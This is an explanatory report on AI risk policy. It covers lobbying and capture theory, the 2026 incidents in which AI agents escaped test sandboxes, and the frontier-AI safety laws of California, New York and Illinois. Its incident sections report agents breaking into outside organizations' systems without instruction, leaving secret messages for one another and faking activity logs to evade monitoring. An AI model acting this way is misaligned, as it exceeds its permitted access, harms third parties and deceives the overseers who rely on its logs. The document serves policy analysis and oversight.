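# What governments can do about advanced AI risk through regulation, public service and lobbying

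## The risks, the three levers and the incentives of politicians

Advanced AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The harm can come from misuse, accident or loss of human control. A gang that uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is misusing it. A bad mistake by a model that helps to run a power grid is an accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

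The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Misuse is already happening, as criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. The experts knew less about biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The experts judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Their evidence dates from before December 2025, and the field changes a lot in a year. They called the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may pass useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

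### Why developers may spend too little on safety

A developer has reasons to make its models safe, since unsafe ones lose customers and invite lawsuits. But it considers only its own losses. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI harm as a typical case. The incentive to prevent harm weakens further when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Competition also weakens it, because a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one.

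The gap can appear even where there is no risk of disaster. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add safety training of their own and compete for customers. The provider may spend too little, because its money is already spent when it bargains and the firms keep part of what the safer model saves them. The firms tend to spend more than would maximize the industry's joint profit, because lower costs let each of them take sales from the others. Competition therefore does not always erode safety. However, the model covers only minor errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice.

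The outlook is worse for catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes competing AI firms as mostly putting off the problem in a race to the bottom. The economist Steven Shavell gave another reason in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company cannot lose more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds that amount, additional victims cost the shareholders nothing. Several leading developers have nevertheless adopted common safety measures voluntarily, but there is little evidence on how well such measures hold up over the years.

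### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems while it was testing their hacking ability in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet, then compromised systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data, as well as part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to do this. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the head of the testing organization METR told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the odd behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled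 a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the time of that report, it had contacted two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, and a search of some 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In July the company thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values and goals, but by September it was calling the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions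 in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases of unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company rated the impact as minimal.

These accidents had some features of a loss of control, but they did not meet the experts' definition because people stopped the agents and took their systems back. They also illustrate the externality, since some of the damage fell on people who had no part in the tests.

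Some observers suspect OpenAI of salesmanship. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI has always described its models as dangerous, and that investors take this to mean the models are powerful (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Salesmanship may well explain some of the tone, but it does not explain away the intrusion, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part.

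### Three levers and six kinds of rule

Governments control two of the three levers. They can make rules, and they can employ people with the technical skill to test models and judge companies' claims. Companies and citizens control the third, which is to press governments to act or hold back through lobbying, campaigns and election money. The levers depend on one another. A legal duty to test a model achieves little if no official can tell a good test from a bad one, and legislators seldom vote for either the duty or the official's salary unless somebody pushes them.

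Rules differ in how much choice they leave to the developer. Disclosure rules are the lightest. For example, a law may require a company to publish a safety framework describing which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, but the company still decides what to write in it. Incident reporting rules go further, because the company must tell a public authority about serious harm or near misses that it might have preferred to keep quiet. Audits bring in an outside body to check the developer's claims. Their value depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and who pays for the audit.

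Liability makes the developer pay for the harm that its model does and leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the Senate hearing in September 2026, described it as "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability is hard to prove because harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application and the user. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that criminal statutes traditionally depend on human intent, which makes them a poor fit for autonomous systems. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Strict liability still leaves Shavell's problem of the company that cannot pay. *When Does Regulation by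 Insurance Work?* therefore proposes making insurance against catastrophes compulsory, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions.

Under licensing, a company may not release a model, or in some versions develop it, until the government approves. The company has to show that the model is safe enough, instead of officials having to show that it is dangerous. A ban does not allow for approval at all.

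A rule that is stronger in this sense may still have less effect. Officials can hand out licences as a formality, and a disclosure law with heavy fines may then change behaviour more. Many such rules also apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, known as a compute threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these thresholds are becoming somewhat less effective, because developers can now improve a model by having it compute more while it answers.

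### Who has reason to organize

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often beats a large group with more at stake in total. In an invented example, a proposed AI safety rule would cost five firms 20 million dollars each and benefit 300 million people by one dollar each. The total benefit would be 300 million dollars, three times the total cost of 100 million, so the rule is a good one.

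Suppose that a lobbying campaign costing 10 million dollars would decide the matter. If the firms split the cost, each pays 2 million to save 20 million. They do not even need to cooperate, since a single firm could pay for the whole campaign and still come out 10 million ahead. This meets Olson's condition for a group to get what it wants without any special organization, which is that at least one member must gain more than the whole effort costs. Each citizen, by contrast, gains one dollar from an effort that costs 10 million. A little over three cents from everybody would cover it, but one person's three cents would not change whether they get the rule. Even the time needed to read one article about the rule is worth more than the dollar the reader would gain from it.

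With AI risk, the dollar is even harder to notice. It might be a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million dollars, and if the rule works, nobody will ever learn who would have been a victim.

Olson's logic implies that companies will follow every draft of an AI bill while the public follows almost none. Citizens may tell pollsters that they want rules, but politicians also consider salience, or how much the issue affects people's votes. Laws of this kind do pass, however. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to American rules on car safety and pollution, which passed when an activist or a legislator took up the public's cause and used a scandal to shame the opposition. Olson conceded that his theory is less useful for explaining groups whose members join out of conviction. If both are right, the push for AI rules will probably come from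 a few committed people and rich donors, and companies will regain influence once public attention fades.

### What companies want from a regulator

The five firms may not stay united. If one of them already does everything the rule requires, the rule costs it nothing while each of its four rivals pays 20 million dollars, so that firm has a reason to lobby for the rule.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They want subsidies, fixed prices and, above all, barriers to new competitors. Part of his evidence was the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the 1930s, which tended to be tighter where trucks threatened the railways' business more and where farmers owned fewer trucks. This pattern is called regulatory capture, the steering of a rule or a regulator towards the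 industry's interests and away from the public's. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture does not require bribery. It adds that groups other than AI companies could also capture an AI regulator, because lawyers, universities, the healthcare industry and media companies may all want protection from AI.

For AI, Stigler's theory predicts that big developers will support duties they already meet, and that licensing is the tool most worth capturing, since whoever influences the licences influences who may compete. But capture can also mean weak rules or none. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and weak or absent rules were among the outcomes that worried the experts most. A company's position on a rule proves nothing if both support and opposition count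 as signs of capture, so one has to work out who would gain from the rule.

### When attention turns into law

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. Kingdon described three mostly independent streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists keep ready, and politics, which includes elections, the national mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when the streams meet, and it usually closes soon. A focusing event, such as a crash or an epidemic, pushes a problem up the agenda, usually by confirming a worry people already had.

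The agents' break-ins had this effect on the problem stream. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported that 29 lawmakers wrote to OpenAI in August and 22 to Anthropic, with a call for hearings. The proposals were less ready. People who all spoke of a "warning shot" wanted quite different remedies. Nate Soares, co-author of a book on extinction risk from AI, took it as a reason not to make models smarter. Marius Hobbhahn of the testing company Apollo Research wanted independent evaluations throughout development, and OpenAI wanted better safeguards.

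The politics stream did not favour legislation. By mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that companies could regulate themselves, and no bill had enough support to move before the midterm elections. Kingdon's account predicts that such conditions will produce hearings but no statute, with a second chance if another incident occurs under a different Congress. The account explains windows afterwards better than it forecasts them. Governments with existing powers did not need to wait for new legislation. The EU began to investigate both companies, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape a test. The White House relied on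 a voluntary accord with six companies.

### Rivals in other jurisdictions

Johnson's main objection to a moratorium was that America would lose its edge to China. Senator Joni Ernst made the same argument at the September hearing: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this and asked why China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

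Legal scholars have long worried that governments will loosen their rules to attract business. William Cary, in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), described how American states, led by Delaware, loosened their company law to attract incorporations, and called it a race for the bottom. David Vogel found the reverse in *Trading Up* (1995). Carmakers that had to meet California's strict emission limits to sell there had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and standards rose. Which outcome to expect for AI probably depends on whether a law covers selling models or developing them. A company can avoid a rule on development by moving the work, but to avoid a rule on sales in a large market it has to give up that market. Large markets should therefore regulate first. This mechanism is weak between the United States and China, since neither government can count on access to its market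 to make the other's developers comply.

### What officials know

Everything above assumes that governments know what there is to regulate, which they mostly learn from the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers usually recognize their own ignorance and turn to experts, who in AI are largely the dominant technology companies and have a stake in the answer. Companies can also get their way by providing too much information. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) showed how interest groups overwhelm an American agency with technical detail until only those with money at stake can follow the proceedings.

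Such governments would probably write rules in the companies' own terms and hear of dangers late. The events of summer 2026 partly support this. If Anthropic had not decided to search and publish, the two organizations it reached might never have known of the intrusions, and Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many more incidents may go unreported.

The alternative is for officials to test models themselves. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published what its own staff had seen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute did not have to wait for a company to report this, but its staff had deliberately left internet access on,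 which was their standard practice at the time, so the government's own test exposed outsiders to harm.

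## California, New York and Illinois: laws on safety plans and incident reports

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so its binding rules for frontier models come mostly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, though only California's was in force in early December 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's legislature had first passed a tougher bill, and people still argue about whether the governor was right to veto it.

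### The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, reached the governor in 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required developers to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to commission an outside audit every year, and to maintain a "kill switch". If a breach of these duties caused harm, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later breaches.

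Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the groundwork for today's AI, backed the bill, as did the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought it, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have stifled innovation. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to the governor, which is unusual for a state bill, and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

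Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state had a role in regulating AI.

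These reasons do not fit well with the bill Newsom signed a year later. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the law should cover more models, but this bill again covered only those above a compute threshold and reserved most of its duties for companies with high revenue. He probably cared more about how much the law required of the industry than about which models it covered. Early in his message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

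### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work out a policy, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts. Under their approach, "trust but verify", companies manage the risks and disclose how they do it, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed this approach. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits, which the committee had postponed until 2030 so that enough auditors could start operating, but the final law doesn't require any. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The final law also omits the vetoed bill's kill switch and liability for harm. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and *Governor Newsom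 signs SB 53* (2025) presented it as good for both innovation and public safety.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning. A machine performing a billion billion calculations per second would take more than three years to do that many. A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

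The duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or which does more than one billion dollars of damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
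- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. The law does not specify which abilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough. A developer could presumably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them. It can change the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

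With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role outsiders played in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. Materially false or misleading statements about these risks are illegal, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

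The same office receives reports of "critical safety incidents". The statute recognizes four kinds: unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury; a catastrophic risk coming true; a developer's loss of control of a model that results in death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The reports are not public, but from 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymized summary every year.

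SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, the federal government or their superiors. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection against punishment is fairly strong, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed SB 53's coverage.

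Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach one million dollars per violation, depending on severity. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so it provides no fine for smaller ones that fail to report.

### A serious incident at a company with a billion dollars in revenue

Suppose a developer had one billion dollars in revenue last year and has trained a model above the compute threshold, which makes it a large frontier developer. On 1 March, its staff discover that the model has escaped their control, tampered with a hospital's equipment and injured two patients. Two injuries are far below the 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk, but loss of control that causes any bodily injury is a critical safety incident.

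If other patients are still in imminent danger, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, by 2 March. By 16 March it must also report to the Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company can file an amended report if it learns more. It must also follow any rules in its own safety framework for such cases. SB 53 does not require it to turn off the model or inform the public.

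If a company with one billion dollars in revenue fails to report, it can be fined at most one million dollars. That is 0.1% of its revenue, equivalent to 60 dollars for a person who earns 60,000. If the company also broke its own framework and lied about doing so, the attorney general could seek three fines, totaling up to 0.3% of revenue. The cap is the same for larger companies, so for a developer with 50 billion dollars in revenue, one fine is at most 0.002% of revenue.

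SB 53 would not have required a report if the model had locked the hospital out of its accounts and cost it 20 million dollars, but had not hurt anyone or deceived anyone at the company.

### New York's law before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. When Bores later ran for Congress, a super PAC with AI industry money opposed him. Their bill banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a ban that SB 53 does not include. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than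 $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Governor Kathy Hochul responded by proposing a complete rewrite of the bill. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), negotiations nearly stalled because Hochul treated the rewrite as her best offer and legislators could not accept so much weakening, but their leaders eventually won some concessions. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would soon replace most of it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". For about three months, New York therefore had a law that nobody expected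 to apply as written. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) advised companies to prepare for the promised version instead.

Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026. It closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. The ban on releasing dangerous models was dropped, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A revenue threshold of $500 million replaced the threshold based on computing costs, which exempts a company that has raised enough money to train a powerful model but has not yet earned much. The bill originally required outside audits too, but lost that requirement during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

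The legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days. They also gained an office with power to make rules for AI developers, housed in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's emergency office has no comparable power. SB 53 lets it accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's own, but leaves changes to the law's main definitions to the legislature. New York's officials could, in principle, tighten the duties without a new vote, which may matter more than the provisions the sponsors lost. Whether they do will depend on the governor and the people hired to run the office. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

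### Illinois adds auditors

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law that makes large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance each year. California and New York had both dropped this idea. The law is not yet in force. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, expects most provisions to apply from 1 January 2027. The audits will begin on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. They will apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a repeated violation would cost a company with $1 billion in revenue at most 0.3% of that revenue.

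The auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own framework. They can catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but they would pass a company that never promised to test for that danger. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which is normal in financial auditing and a known source of problems there.

Still, the aftermath of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows why a legal right to look inside a company would be useful. OpenAI invited the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Mission Local, it limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, a span of 18 days, although it had detected odd behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A company can set such terms when it invites its own examiners, but would have less room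 to do so under a mandatory audit. Even so, audits in Illinois cover compliance rather than the causes of an accident.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes fierce lobbying by the technology industry against the Illinois bill, in which Anthropic and OpenAI did not take part. Stigler's theory easily explains their absence, since a yearly audit is a small expense for the biggest developers and a larger one for a company just over the revenue threshold. The two companies may also simply have thought the bill was good.

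### The first eleven months of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The biggest developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, as the statute's preamble states, so the new element was the duty to comply with them. That duty was soon in dispute. In May, OpenAI published the framework it wrote for the law. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a tier from one to three for each kind.

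The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then compared the framework with the documents that OpenAI released alongside its models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the group found no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and accused OpenAI of at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. Under that document, OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability at the highest level of danger. But according to the Midas Project, the document has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the July break-in had made most urgent.

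The watchdog's argument appears stronger on the published facts. A company that promises a rating for every model and publishes none hardly fulfils that promise by publishing a different rating for some of the same dangers. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most three million dollars.

Incident reporting has worked less well. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the law focuses on incidents that kill, injure or do catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first is right as far as it goes, since nobody was hurt. The second is open to doubt, because the statute's exception covers tests designed to elicit deception,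 and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. METR reported later in August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer to escape monitoring. The state would still have to show that this behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that it did not.

The later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to Mission Local. Nobody outside the government knows how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

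The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active. He opened an investigation into the break-in in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. Public nuisance is a much older legal claim than SB 53 and does not depend on the reporting threshold that the break-in did not meet. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so any penalty was unlikely to come soon.

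### Does disclosure change anything?

Wiener now believes the vetoed bill would have covered the break-in. This is plausible for reporting, because SB 1047 counted it as an incident if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the break-in. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that mandatory audits could have been under way by now, along with an obligation to take further precautions. But OpenAI's own staff had misjudged the early signs, and a yearly auditor might have done no better. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, said they did not regret their opposition, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

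I think the more fundamental problem with disclosure is that companies decide what to promise, though critics can also point to the missing incident reports and the small fines.

A law that punishes broken promises but requires few specific ones gives a company a reason to promise less. Companies already seem to be doing this, though SB 53 may not be the cause. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes and explains them.

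Defenders reply that a published promise means more once the state can enforce it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, concedes that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 but says they then have to follow them. Outsiders with no special access could make the complaint against OpenAI by comparing its framework with the release documents, noticing what was missing, and calling the omission a violation of law. Before 2026, the same omission would have broken a voluntary commitment, with no legal penalty.

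The other defence is that disclosure gives later lawmakers evidence to use. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because the law generates evidence about risks before the state commits to stricter rules. They regard it as a first step, and say that California still needs better evaluation and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their project also shows how small this field is. Since working on it, one of the writers has moved to the emergency office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

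So far, SB 53 has done more to make companies' promises enforceable than to reveal accidents. Most of the public record of incidents comes from company announcements, none of which the law required. The case for the law will look stronger if the 2027 summary includes incidents that were not already public.

The accidents have nevertheless led politicians to act. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company was under investigation at the time and had reason to appear cooperative. Wider reporting duties would also bind competitors that had disclosed less. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also signed SB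 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

The governor's office announced the resulting proposals on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They go beyond SB 1047 in some respects. The state would set minimum standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and legislature will decide whether to adopt them. Congress could also override them, since SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

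## Congress: overriding state laws or creating a federal regulator

The US Congress could override California's SB 53 and the similar laws of New York and Illinois with a single statute. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to suspend most state AI laws for ten years, with no federal standard to replace them. By early December 2026 members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a federal regulator of frontier models. None has become law, and all three would leave stricter state laws in force.

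### How a federal law displaces a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by passing a statute that bars states from regulating a certain matter. Even without such a provision, courts can find preemption if nobody could obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or if federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state law.

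The effect of a federal AI law on state laws depends largely on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is more like a ceiling, because it forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services even where there is no federal rule. If a federal AI law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York's 72-hour deadline would stay in force if the law set a floor, but would be overridden if it set a ceiling.

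A president cannot override state laws by executive order alone. Such an order directs federal officials, who can use only the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given them.

### Why companies want one national rule

A developer sells the same model in all 50 states and cannot easily train a separate one for Illinois. The strictest large state may therefore set the rule for the whole country, as California did for car emissions. Each additional state law also brings its own definitions, forms and fines. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents one of the federal bills partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of 50 state laws.

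So far, state laws on frontier AI do not differ much. A company that reports every serious incident to both California and New York within 72 hours meets both deadlines. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks.

In an invented example, if complying with each state law took ten employees at $300,000 a year each, three laws would cost a developer $9 million a year. That is 1.8% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.018% for one that takes in $50 billion. Thirty such laws with no overlap would cost them 18% and 0.18%. Compliance costs are therefore a decent argument for protecting smaller developers, but they hardly explain why the biggest companies care so much.

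AI companies probably worry more about a single state passing a strict rule, such as the cap on recursive self-improvement that Governor Newsom's office proposed in November. Lobbying one legislature also costs less than lobbying fifty, and Congress seldom returns to a subject once it has legislated, so a weak federal law that blocks stricter state rules may last for many years. "One national standard" can mean a strong rule or almost none. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress to be much weaker than the main bill already there.

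### The ten-year moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of most state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass budget measures by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation. Most other bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the Senate.

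The Byrd rule keeps provisions with no real effect on the budget out of budget reconciliation bills, and a ban on state AI laws has very little effect on it. *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around this by tying the moratorium to a federal programme that pays for broadband, so that states that wanted the money would have to comply.

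This may have helped with the procedure but not with the politics, because many Republican governors and state attorneys general had AI laws of their own to protect, for instance on child safety. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter, five-year version, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

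The margin overstates the opposition. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it, and even Senator Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. Still, the vote showed that Congress would not override state laws without something in return.

### The executive order and its task force

Congressional leaders also failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill at the end of 2025. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

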